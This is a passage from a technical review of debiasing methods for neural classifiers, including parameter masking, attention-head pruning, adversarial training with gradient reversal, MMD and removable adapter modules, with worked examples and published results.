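If the similarity is close to 1, changing the row affects both pronouns alike, as expected of a row that handles grammar. If it is close to −1, any change that makes "he" more likely makes "she" less likely. PCGU picks the k pieces with the lowest similarity and freezes the rest. It then adjusts the chosen pieces in small gradient steps, rather than setting them to zero, to make the pronoun more often linked to the occupation in news text less probable.

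In the cased version of BERT-base, Yu and colleagues updated 3,000 of about 114,000 rows at each step. The share of test items on which the model scored the stereotyped sentence higher fell from 56.9% to 53.4%, where 50% is neutral. The share on which it scored a meaningful sentence above a nonsensical one fell from 87.3% to 83.7%. Updating all the weights brought the stereotype figure closer to neutral, at 51.3%, but reduced the share for meaningful sentences to 59.6%. Choosing single weights at random had about the same effect as updating all of them, so the selection method seems to protect the model's language ability.

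The reduction in bias is less certain. On a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotypes fell only from 55.1% to 54.8%. Yu and colleagues also tested only pre-trained models filling in a hidden word, because fine-tuning can introduce new bias. It is therefore unclear whether PCGU works on a fine-tuned classifier, where the dementia shortcut arises.

### Learning the mask

All these scores rate parameters separately, although the effect of removing one may depend on which others have been removed. With a learned mask, the parameters are chosen together. Each weight, or block of weights, gets a gate, and training adjusts the gates while the weights stay frozen.

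Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, did this with the attention matrices of BERT-base, adapting a compression technique called movement pruning. The model uses

W′ = W ⊙ 1(σ(S) > τ),

where S holds the gate scores, σ squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, and any block whose score is below the threshold τ becomes zero. They trained the gates on an existing debiasing objective, which pushes the vectors of words such as "doctor" and "nurse" to be at right angles to those of "man" and "woman". It needs lists of such words but no labels for people. They tried gates for small square blocks and for whole heads. Two of their sixteen settings show the range of results.

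| Version of BERT-base | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | GLUE, a set of language tasks | Heads removed entirely, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8 | 79.3 | 0 |
| Gates on whole heads | 57.2 | 74.3 | 61 |
| Gates on 32 × 32 blocks | 49.5 | 64.9 | 0 |

Removing small blocks made the stereotype score almost neutral without removing any entire head. Joniak and Aizawa suggest that gender bias is therefore spread over many heads. A badly damaged model would also be expected to score close to neutral, since choosing between sentences at random gives a score of 50. With small blocks, the score on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 58.6 to 2.7.

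The masks were more useful for choosing which layers to debias. They removed most from the middle of the network, so Joniak and Aizawa tried ordinary debiasing, without pruning, on four early-to-middle layers. This lowered the stereotype score to 53.5, compared with 56.9 when they debiased all layers, and the GLUE score was about the same (74.7 and 75.2).

Their gates had no reason to spare the task, because the objective didn't include one. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, add it. They start from a trained image classifier, attach a probe to its final vector and train the probe alongside the gates. The gates minimise

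J = task loss + γ × I(b, b̂),

where I(b, b̂) is the mutual information between the true attribute b and the probe's guess b̂. It is zero when the guesses carry no information about the attribute. The gates start fully open and can take values between 0 and 1, but a temperature setting gradually forces them to one or the other. This is the only method in this group that selects weights by leakage. It requires attribute labels and a training set in which the attribute and the task label are uncorrelated.

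In a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of people, the mask removed about half of the weights and raised accuracy from 80.4% to 87.1%. The probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 72.2% to 50.0%. The best competing method reached 91.4% accuracy on the hair task, but it trains the whole network.

Two points weaken this result. First, the probe is no bigger than the classification head, which makes it a weak test of leakage. In a second task, recognising glasses, it could not predict gender even from the unpruned network, which is surprising for a network that processes faces. Second, a developer who has balanced data could train on it instead, which was the most effective remedy in Tan and colleagues' comparison.

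Nahon and colleagues also found a limit that should apply to ablation generally. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99% to 99.9% of cases. On images with unrelated colours, the masked network reached 97.8% accuracy after training at 99%, but only 22.3% after training at 99.9%, where the best competing method reached 94.0%. They attribute this to the network having hardly learned the shapes of the digits from so few exceptions, which left no good subnetwork to find. The correlation in the dementia experiments is much weaker, since gender predicts the diagnosis only 83% of the time even at α = 5. But Sheng and colleagues had far fewer examples, and a classifier that has learned few clinical signs has little else to use once the shortcut is removed.

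### Testing whole attention heads

BERT-base has 144 attention heads, few enough to remove each in turn and see what happens. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, did this for models that generate text, giving each head h two scores:

z_bias(h) = bias with h − bias without h,

z_ppl(h) = perplexity with h − perplexity without h.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Bias is the difference in how toxic the model's continuations are when the prompt mentions different groups. The method first protects the heads that matter most for perplexity, then removes those with the highest bias scores from the rest. In GPT-2, which also has 144 heads, protecting 30% and removing 10% would mean protecting about 43 heads and removing the 14 with the highest bias scores among the other 101.

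Protecting about 30% of the heads worked best in five of the six models that Zayed and colleagues tested. Gender bias fell by 39.5% in the smaller GPT-Neo model, by 19.5% in GPT-2 and by only 8% in Llama 2. They also ran controls, which the weight-masking studies lack, and these showed that the perplexity and bias scores both help. Removing heads at random often badly damaged the model. Removing the heads that mattered least for perplexity did not reliably reduce bias. Removing heads by bias score alone usually reduced bias more, but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels.

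The scores don't account for interactions between heads, as Zayed and colleagues acknowledge. If two heads carry the same gender signal, removing only one of them changes little, so both look harmless.

The same procedure would be easy to try on a dementia classifier, with ΔFPR in place of toxicity and AUPRC in place of perplexity. It would take 144 evaluations and no further training. But the test sets are small, so the effect of one head on ΔFPR would probably be smaller than the noise.

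### Neurons and features in newer models

A neuron here is one entry of the vector between the two matrices of a feed-forward layer. Work on neurons has continued since integrated gap gradients. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) lists a 2024 method that eliminates "bias neurons" from instruction-following models and a 2025 method that deactivates neurons shared between fairness and privacy. It also compares three ways of finding neurons associated with feminine, masculine and gender-neutral wording in Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

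- **LAPE** measures how often each neuron is active on each kind of text and picks those whose activity is concentrated in one kind.
- **sNeuron-TST** picks the neurons with the highest activation for each kind of text and discards any that appear on more than one list.
- **The exclusivity score**, which is new in their study, combines the difference in average activation, scaled both by its spread and by its size on the other texts, with the difference in the odds that the neuron is active. A neuron must score highest for one gender and pass several thresholds.

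All three methods need sentences labelled by gender, but no gradients. To test them, You et al. prompted each model to rewrite sentences in a target gender with the neurons assigned to the other two genders switched off. If the neurons were specific to their assigned genders, words of the target gender should stay as common or become more common. The table gives the change in the share of these words, in percentage points, on the larger of the study's two datasets.

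| Model and target | sNeuron-TST | LAPE | Exclusivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, feminine | −3.80 | −4.00 | +0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5, masculine | +0.17 | −2.03 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, neutral | +3.40 | +5.81 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, feminine | −4.37 | −0.19 | +0.89 |
| Llama 3.1, masculine | −2.37 | −1.65 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, neutral | −10.42 | −0.63 | −0.31 |

With the two older methods, switching off "masculine" and "neutral" neurons often made it harder for the model to write feminine sentences, so those neurons evidently had functions beyond the ones they were labeled with. The exclusivity score avoids this problem, but its effects are so small that many of the neurons it finds may not matter much. A change of 0.17 points is about one extra word in 600. The direction of the effect is also unstable. On the smaller dataset, raising one threshold from 0.08 to 0.12 turned a gain of 0.07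 points in feminine words into a loss of 0.22.

Human ratings were more favourable. With the neurons switched off, the share of rewrites judged to have the right gender rose from 85% to 99% for one annotator and from 87% to 94% for the other. One of them also found that the share preserving the meaning fell from 93% to 86%.

The methods also select neurons in different layers. In Qwen 2.5 on the smaller dataset, 91% of the neurons selected by the exclusivity score were in the first six layers, while 42% of those selected by LAPE were in layers 16 to 25. sNeuron-TST takes a fixed number from every layer, so its even spread isn't evidence about the model. The study examines wording and uses no task classifier or probe, so it can't show whether switching off these neurons would stop a model from using gender in a decision.

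Such trouble may arise partly because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to get around this. It learns to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features", many of which a person can interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used such features in a procedure called SHIFT. They found the features that most affected an occupation classifier, inspected them to judge which ones concerned gender, and ablated those. The procedure needs no balanced data, because a person separates the gender features from the occupation features. However, it needs a trained autoencoder for the model, and it can only remove signals that a person recognises. A person can easily spot a feature for "she" but may miss one for a slightly more feminine way of describing a drawing.

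### Replacing the mask with graded fine-tuning

In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, which controls how fast debiasing may change that weight. They developed the method for medical images, as a successor to their earlier version, which used a yes-or-no mask.

The method uses two functions. The prediction loss L measures errors on the diagnosis. The bias function B takes, for each true label, the average log of the predicted probability in the two groups, and adds up the absolute differences. The importance of weight i for each is the average squared gradient,

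I_B,i = E[(∂B/∂θᵢ)²] and I_L,i = E[(∂L/∂θᵢ)²].

After rescaling both within each layer, the mask value is

Mᵢ = | tanh( I_B,i / I_L,i ) |.

Suppose a weight scores 0.8 for bias and 0.2 for prediction. The ratio is 4 and the mask value is almost 1, so the weight can change at nearly full speed. If the scores are swapped, the mask value is 0.24. A weight that matters equally for both gets 0.76, so weights that serve both purposes can still change a good deal.

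Fine-tuning then has two stages. In the first, the classification head stays frozen and the rest of the network trains on a loss dominated by B, with each weight's gradient multiplied by Mᵢ. In the second, head weights whose mask value is at or above the head's average are set to zero, and the whole head trains on a loss dominated by L. The second stage is therefore an ablation followed by retraining. Both stages need images labelled with the diagnosis and the attribute. For skin tone, Yan and colleagues used about 3,600 balanced images, compared with 45,489 for the original training.

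The paper compares the graded ("soft") mask with a random soft mask and with a hard mask, which lets fine-tuning change only the weights above a threshold and does not set any to zero. The network, a ResNet-50, classified skin lesions in images from collections it had not trained on. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the odds gap combines the differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

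| | Skin tone: AUC | ΔSP | Odds gap | Gender: AUC | ΔSP | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.586 | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.788 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Random soft mask | 0.615 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.787 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Hard mask | 0.622 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.788 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Soft mask | 0.668 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.789 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The soft mask was best on every measure. Yan and colleagues write that the hard mask also beat the random mask, but for gender the hard mask was less fair. Even the random mask reduced both gaps about half as much as the soft mask did for skin tone, and about two thirds as much for gender, where the remaining difference is within the variation between training runs. Much of the benefit therefore comes from simply fine-tuning on a fairness loss, and a smaller part from knowing which weights to change.

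This doesn't show how Dual Filter would compare with a random mask, because with a random soft mask the loss still moves every weight in a useful direction, while random zeroing doesn't use the loss. When Yan and colleagues changed only the head, AUC for skin tone stayed at 0.586 and the odds gap was still 0.146, which does agree with what Sheng and colleagues found.

The method is described as independent of architecture, but it was tested on three convolutional image networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and DenseNet-121), so there is no evidence yet that the mask values would be as useful in a transformer.

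### What the choice of score changes

| Method | What it needs | Unit | What happens to the selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasWipe (Mamta and colleagues) | Texts with a removable identity word | Single weight | Set to zero |
| PCGU (Yu and colleagues) | Paired sentences, gradients | Row or column | Small gradient steps |
| Learned gates (Joniak and Aizawa) | Word lists, gradients | Block or head | Set to zero |
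| Learned gates (Nahon and colleagues) | Both kinds of label, balanced data, gradients | Weight or neuron | Set to zero |
| Head scores (Zayed and colleagues) | Prompts that mention groups | Attention head | Removed |
| SWiFT (Yan and colleagues) | Both kinds of label, balanced data, gradients | Single weight | Gradient steps of graded size |

Some scores have a sign, which shows whether removing a parameter would make the model more or less fair. Suppose a classifier has a ΔFPR of 0.20, which would fall to 0.12 without head A and rise to 0.30 without head B. Zayed and colleagues' formula gives A a score of +0.08 and B a score of −0.10, so their method removes A and keeps B. A score based on size alone would rank B first, and removing B would make the model less fair. Dual Filter could make this mistake because its update sizes have no sign. SWiFT's squared gradients have no sign either,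 but its loss determines the direction in which each weight moves.

The size of the unit limits which scores can be used. PCGU's similarity is meaningless for a single weight, because the cosine between two single numbers is always 1 or −1. It is less clear whether smaller units give better results. In Joniak and Aizawa's experiments, removing small blocks reduced bias more than removing whole heads but did much more damage. Nahon and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy on hair colour between removing weights (87.1%) and removing whole neurons (87.0%). They trained their gates with a task loss to avoid removing too much, which may matter more than the size of the unit.

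Removing the wrong parameters does more harm than adjusting them. PCGU compares only the directions of gradients, so it can select a row that has almost no effect on either pronoun. The gradient step for such a row is tiny and harmless, but zeroing the row would destroy whatever else it does. Yan and colleagues' comparison of SWiFT with two pruning methods is consistent with this. On gender in skin images, DiffPrune, the better of the two, nearly matched SWiFT's odds gap (0.012 against 0.010) and had a smaller ΔSP, but its AUC was 0.768 against SWiFT's 0.789. FairPrune's AUC fell to 0.691. With a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, FairPrune's AUC dropped from 0.880 to 0.715.

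Adjustment requires labelled data and another round of training. The developer also has to weigh a fairness loss against a task loss again, a trade-off that Sheng and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

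## The case for training the model against an adversary

Despite that trade-off, adversarial training lets the model learn new evidence for the task, which a mask cannot do. Zeroing weights leaves a dementia classifier with only the clinical signs it has already learned. An adversary acts while the model is still learning the task and every parameter can change. As gendered phrasing becomes less useful, training on the remaining errors pushes the model towards other evidence, such as details missing from the description of the drawing. The developer doesn't have to find the weights that hold the gender signal, because the gradient reaches all of them.

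*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) reports the result this argument predicts. The researchers trained a sentiment classifier on tweets where dialect, used as a proxy for race, matched the sentiment label 80% of the time, and tested it on balanced data. Training against one adversary raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.3% and cut the gap in true positive rates from 31.8 to 13.0 points. With Dual Filter, by contrast, AUPRC fell slightly even on a test set where the gender shortcut was misleading. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but Han and colleagues' result shows that a model can lose a shortcut and get better at its task.

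### The objective and gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, devised the usual technique to help an image classifier trained on one kind of picture work on another. Their network has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and two heads that read this vector. One head predicts the task label. The other, the adversary, predicted which collection a picture came from; for debiasing, it predicts the sensitive attribute. With weights θ_f for the encoder, θ_y for the task head and θ_d for the adversary, the objective is

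min over θ_f, θ_y and max over θ_d of: L_task(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_adv(θ_f, θ_d).

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over θ_d makes the adversary as accurate as possible, while minimising over θ_f makes it fail. Training handles both at once:

1. The encoder turns a transcript into a vector h, and both heads receive it.
2. Each head makes its prediction and adjusts its own weights to reduce its own error.
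3. The task head's gradient passes back into the encoder unchanged.
4. The adversary's gradient first passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. This layer has no effect on the way forward.
5. The encoder adds the two gradients and takes an ordinary step: θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_f), where μ is the learning rate.

Suppose the encoder has a single weight, w = 0.5, and computes h = wu, where u is +1 for feminine phrasing and −1 for masculine. The task head assigns probability σ(h) to dementia, and the adversary assigns probability σ(2h) to "woman". A transcript from a woman with dementia has feminine phrasing, so u = 1 and h = 0.5.

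- The task head gives dementia a probability of 0.62. The gradient for w is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38.
- The adversary gives "woman" a probability of 0.73. The gradient for w is (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54.

Both gradients are negative, so a larger w would lower both heads' losses. With μ = 0.1 and no adversary, w would rise to 0.538 and the model would rely more on gender. With λ = 1, reversal changes the adversary's gradient from −0.54 to +0.54, so the two gradients sum to +0.16 and w falls to 0.484. In the same step, the adversary's weight rises from 2 to 2.013, making it slightly better at reading the signal that the encoder is shrinking.

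### What λ controls, and why training can be unstable

λ sets how much task performance the encoder will give up to hide the attribute. In the example, w still rises at λ = 0.5 and only starts to fall at about λ = 0.7. At λ = 20, w jumps to −0.54. The adversary still expects positive values for women, so it gets everyone wrong, but h separates women from men as clearly as before with the sign reversed. The adversary then learns the new sign, and the encoder can flip it back. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces a fixed loss, whereas here every update to one side changes the problem for the other.

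In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that the wrong settings make it diverge quickly. When Elazar and Goldberg raised λ above 5, accuracy on the main task never rose above chance. Han and colleagues found that the gaps between groups shrank as λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, but values above about 16 made the model more biased.

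Ganin and Lempitsky reduce the problem by raising λ gradually:

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the share of training completed. λ starts at 0, when the adversary's gradients are mostly noise, and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. The best final value varies between tasks. Han and colleagues settled on 0.8, while Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, a comparison of 13 debiasing methods for recognising emotion in speech, used 3.2.

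Adversarial training is also harder when the attribute correlates with the label. An adversary, like a probe, can then predict gender from signs of dementia, so training would push the encoder to remove those signs too. Training the adversary only on healthy speakers would avoid this. The correlation doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, though, since accuracy still rose on Han and colleagues' data, where the correlation was even stronger.

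### What a new probe recovers

An encoder can still contain information about the attribute when the adversary does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. The new probe was more accurate than the adversary in every case, and it still beat chance when they used stronger adversaries.

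| Training | Race, from a sentiment model | Gender, from a mention model | Age, from a mention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best of five larger adversaries | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best of the other λ values | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

The standard adversary removed more than half of the race leakage from the sentiment model, but only about a sixth of the gender leakage. Race was also harder to remove from a model that predicts whether a tweet mentions another user, where the new probe reached 63.1%.

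The sign-flipping example suggests why the adversary's score is misleading. At each step, the encoder is trained only against the current adversary, while a new probe is trained on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg found that new probes recovered the attribute even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, so the leak is not limited to unseen tweets. Rare words may be part of the cause, since tweets that almost every probe classified correctly tended to contain rarer words, whose vectors receive few updates during training.

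In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned what these probes had learned. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the trained probes on other texts. After adversarial training, the probes predicted gender correctly 53.7% of the time and age 53.5% on tweets by new authors from the same collection. On two other sets of tweets, accuracy for gender was 52.6% and 50.7%. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy for both attributes was near chance or below, except for age on blogs (55.1%). Probes for the model trained without an adversary also mostly failed on the new texts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on patterns peculiar to one sample, and they state that this doesn't show whether adversarial training works.

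Their criticism applies less to race, which they did not re-examine. Elazar and Goldberg had tried 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, and recovered race from them more often (59.7%) than from the original test tweets. A probe's failure on blogs also doesn't prove that the blog vectors contain no gender information, because a probe trained on blogs might find some. A clinic that trains and uses its classifier on one kind of transcript should care about patterns specific to that kind too.

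### Stronger and more varied adversaries

No single setting in Elazar and Goldberg's table is best for all three attributes. The results for larger adversaries and other values of λ are slightly too favorable, because they are the best of several tries, selected on the same data used to report them. Using five adversaries gave the most consistent improvement but lowered task accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with using none. With ten adversaries, the model could not be trained on the main task.

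Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same thing. Han and colleagues therefore penalise overlap between their hidden vectors:

L_diff = λ_diff Σ_{i≠j} ‖h_iᵀ h_j‖²,

where h_i is the hidden vector of adversary i. The penalty is zero when the vectors are at right angles, so each adversary has to look for different evidence. With three such adversaries, the gap in true positive rates fell to 8.4 points, compared with 12.0 for three ordinary adversaries and 13.0 for one. It also varied less between runs, and accuracy was 74.5%.

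The adversaries made the decisions much fairer, but a probe could still recover dialect from the final hidden vector 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% without an adversary. Han and colleagues partly blame their pre-trained encoder, which they kept frozen while training two layers on top of it. That explanation is incomplete, because the probe used the output of those two layers, and they could have learned to discard the dialect signal.

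*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) addresses the leakage objection more directly. It proves that its training procedure converges without leakage under certain conditions, and reports better protection than earlier methods on eight datasets. It also plots the vectors in two dimensions, where male and female biographies form separate groups before training and mix afterwards. The plot is weaker evidence than a probe, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide a difference that a classifier would find.

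Hauzenberger and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained all of BERT-base against five adversarial heads. On tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg used for gender, a new probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 70.4% to 52.3%, and task accuracy did not fall. Adversarial training of a whole transformer can evidently remove much more information about an attribute than the earlier experiments did, at least as measured by a two-layer probe.

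### Matching the groups without an adversary

The model can also learn to give both groups similar internal vectors without a second classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds a penalty on the distance between them:

L_MMD = ‖ (1/|A|) Σ_{x∈A} φ(f(x)) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} φ(f(x)) ‖²,

where A and B are the two groups, f(x) is the internal vector for text x, and φ maps that vector to a larger set of features. If φ left the vectors unchanged, the penalty would compare only the group averages. Suppose one entry of the vector is 0 for every woman, and +1 for half the men and −1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, yet a probe could identify everyone's gender from that entry.

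Hauzenberger and colleagues use a φ based on Gaussian kernels, which measure how close pairs of vectors are:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2s²).

The penalty then equals the average k within A plus the average k within B, minus twice the average k between them. With s = 1, the example gives 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, so the penalty is positive even though A and B have the same average.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't require training the encoder against an adversary, but it removed less sensitive-attribute information than adversarial training in Hauzenberger and colleagues' tests. They measured removal by balanced probe accuracy after full fine-tuning of BERT-base.

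| Attribute and texts | No debiasing | Adversary | MMD | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biographies | 67.2% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 50% |
| Gender, tweets | 70.4% | 52.3% | 62.2% | 50% |
| Age (five groups), tweets | 53.6% | 31.4% | 41.2% | 20% |
| Dialect, tweets | 93.0% | 84.5% | 87.3% | 50% |

Average task accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of these comparisons. The test may favour the adversary somewhat, because the adversarial heads and the probes both have two layers and the same activation function. Both methods did badly on dialect. The dialect labels come from a model that uses the tweets' wording, so hiding dialect means hiding much of that wording.

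MMD shares the adversary's difficulty with correlated labels, and the remedy is similar: compare healthy women only with healthy men.

### CrAWD and other recent methods

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness in speech AI, still describes gradient reversal as the standard adversarial method. It notes that reversal treats every moment of a recording alike, so it may not suppress a cue concentrated in a few moments. Some newer versions give more weight to the parts that reveal the most about the sensitive attribute.

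Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested gradient reversal on 24,000 synthetic CVs. They trained new layers on fixed vectors from nine pre-trained models to predict a hiring score. Before any adversarial training, a classifier predicted gender correctly from the original biographies 97% to 99.5% of the time, and from biographies without names, pronouns and titles 75% to 80% of the time. The adversary improved fairness mainly on the original biographies, so they recommend using it in addition to removing those words, not instead of it. To choose λ and other settings, they ran 50 trials for each of several weights on fairness and took the fairest result whose error stayed within a set limit.

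Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay (CrAWD), described in *Fine-tuning LLMs with Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay for Bias Mitigation* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2025), does not use an adversary. It adds a layer that measures how strongly each token in a text is associated with a short list of sensitive words, such as "he" and "she".

1. The model processes the text and the list separately.
2. In the new attention layer, the text supplies the queries and the list supplies the keys and values. A large attention weight indicates a strong association between a token and a sensitive word.
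3. The layer multiplies the largest 40% of these weights by 0.2 and leaves the others alone.
4. The model joins the layer's output to its ordinary final vector, and the head uses both.

Fine-tuning on the task then uses no attribute labels. Haque and colleagues compared CrAWD with adversarial training on BERT-base, using a dataset of racial hate speech. Their third measure estimates how much the model's attention relies on sensitive words and related context, and lower scores are better.

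| Method | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Reliance on sensitive context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.4% | 0.181 | 0.717 |
| Adversarial training | 91.6% | 0.035 | 0.702 |
| CrAWD | 97.2% | 0.042 | 0.413 |

CrAWD nearly matched the adversary on the gap and was much more accurate. Some of that accuracy may come from the extra layer. Running the layer without shrinking any weights would show how much, but Haque and colleagues compare only factors from 0 to 0.4. They also don't use a probe to measure leakage, which could well remain high because the head still receives the full ordinary final vector.

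The results for text generation are less convincing. When Haque and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on biographies, CrAWD reduced a score for gendered words from 0.86 to 0.34, but perplexity rose from 15.4 to 22.6. On a test of biased word associations, where lower is better, a shrinking factor of 0.2 reduced the score from 0.58 to 0.19. Smaller factors shrink more and should reduce bias further, but a factor of 0.1 gave 0.67 and a factor of 0 gave 0.58. Haque and colleagues chose 0.2 partly for its result on this test, so the improvement may be partly luck.

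Other methods add noise during training or change the training data. *FairNVT* (2026) injects noise while training on top of a frozen BERT-base. On occupation prediction, it reports smaller differences in prediction rates than competing methods, including an adversarially trained BERT, but its leakage was only close to the lowest among them. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continues pre-training on text balanced by swapping gendered words. This reduced BERT-base's score for preferring "he" or "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. As with PCGU, it is unclear whether the improvement would persist after fine-tuning.

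### What adversarial training requires

Adversarial training needs attribute labels, though not necessarily on the examples that have task labels. Ganin and Lempitsky computed the adversary's loss on all their pictures and the task loss only on those with task labels. Similarly, a clinic could add transcripts from speakers whose gender is known but whose diagnosis is not. If most of the added speakers were women, however, the adversary might learn to recognise the source of the transcripts instead of gender.

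Eight of the 13 methods that Lin and colleagues compare need attribute labels. Learning from failure, one of the five that don't, trains a second model that favours easy cues, then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. At α = 3, a second model that relied on gender would fail mostly on men with dementia and healthy women. The main model can best learn clinical signs from these examples.

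Adversarial training also needs access to all the weights to adapt the whole model. A developer who can only obtain vectors from a commercial model has to train new layers on top, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did with OpenAI's vectors. Each new value of λ requires another training run. Changing the base model usually requires retraining too, because, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *fairBERTs*, trained adversarial components seldom transfer. Their own method trains a generator that adds a correction to BERT's final vector, and they report that these corrections also make similar models fairer.

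Each combination of attributes to be removed also needs its own model, unless the adversarial loss trains small removable modules instead of the whole network. Hauzenberger and colleagues point out that some decisions legitimately depend on an attribute, so users may want to switch debiasing off. Gender, for example, may be relevant when a text concerns pregnancy. Offering every combination of gender, race and age would take seven debiased copies of the network plus the original.

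## The case for removable debiasing modules

Three small modules can replace those seven copies. Each one hides a single attribute and leaves the original model unchanged. A developer can load the gender module alone, load gender and age together, or remove both to restore the original predictions exactly.

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, contrast questions about pregnancy, where gender is relevant, with a search for how to become a CEO, where the results should not depend on it. Users also differ in how much accuracy they will give up for fairness, and one model often serves all of them. With modules, a fairness team can also build a gender module for a classifier that another team has already trained and deployed.

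### How an adapter hides an attribute

An adapter is a small network inserted into each transformer block. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, a software package of debiasing methods, write it as

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r,

where h is the block's vector for a token and r is the running vector to which the block adds its output. The matrix D compresses h from d entries to a smaller number m, g is an activation function such as tanh, and U expands the result back to d entries. In BERT-base, d is 768. With m = 384, an adapter has about 590,000 parameters per block, or 7.1 million in all, about 6% of the model's size.

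To train an adapter for debiasing, a developer freezes the rest of the model and applies the usual task loss and adversarial loss, with gradient reversal. Only the adapter's matrices, D and U, change, so they have to cancel the gender signal that the frozen blocks produce.

Take the earlier example of a vector with one number for dementia and one for gender. Let r = h and m = 1, and suppose D selects only the gender number, which is +1 for women and −1 for men. Tanh turns this into +0.76 or −0.76. If U multiplies the result by −1.31 and adds it to the gender number, the total is 0 for everyone, and the dementia number is unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the gender number.

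### A sparse list of changes for each attribute

Hauzenberger and colleagues' method, ModDiffy, changes the model's existing weights θ instead of inserting new layers. For each attribute, it trains a difference subnetwork, which is a list of changes δ to those weights. The model with gender information removed is f(x; θ + δ_gender), and the model with both gender and age information removed is f(x; θ + δ_gender + δ_age). The changes merge into the weights, so they don't slow the model down, whereas an adapter adds computation to every block.

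Each change is a mask multiplied by a magnitude:

δ = m ⊙ w,

where w is the size of the change and m determines whether the weight changes at all. Gradients can't train a mask that jumps between 0 and 1. ModDiffy therefore draws each mask value from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones as well as values in between, and trains a parameter αⱼ that makes a nonzero value more or less likely.

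Training a module minimises the sum of three losses.

- **The task loss** is the ordinary classification error of the altered model, θ + δ.
- **The debiasing loss** comes from an adversary or from MMD.
- **The sparsity loss** is the expected number of weights that change, Σⱼ σ(log αⱼ − log(−γ/ζ)). The constants γ and ζ set the range of the mask distribution before clipping. Hauzenberger and colleagues use −1.5 and 1.5, so the last term is zero and each weight contributes αⱼ/(1 + αⱼ). A weight with αⱼ = 0.05 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with αⱼ = 19 adds 0.95.

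ModDiffy then keeps only the largest weight changes, in at most 1% of BERT-base's weights, and trains those a little longer on the first two losses.

The developer can train the modules alongside the task or after it. In parallel training, each batch of texts first updates θ and the classification head on the task. The gender module then takes a step on its three losses while θ stays frozen, and the age module does the same. In post-hoc training, the developer first trains the classifier, then freezes it and its head and trains the modules. This suits a model already in use, but the head can't adjust to the altered vectors. In both versions, all modules share one head, which keeps their outputs in a form the head can use, so adding separately trained modules together may work.

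### Adding a change or setting a weight to zero

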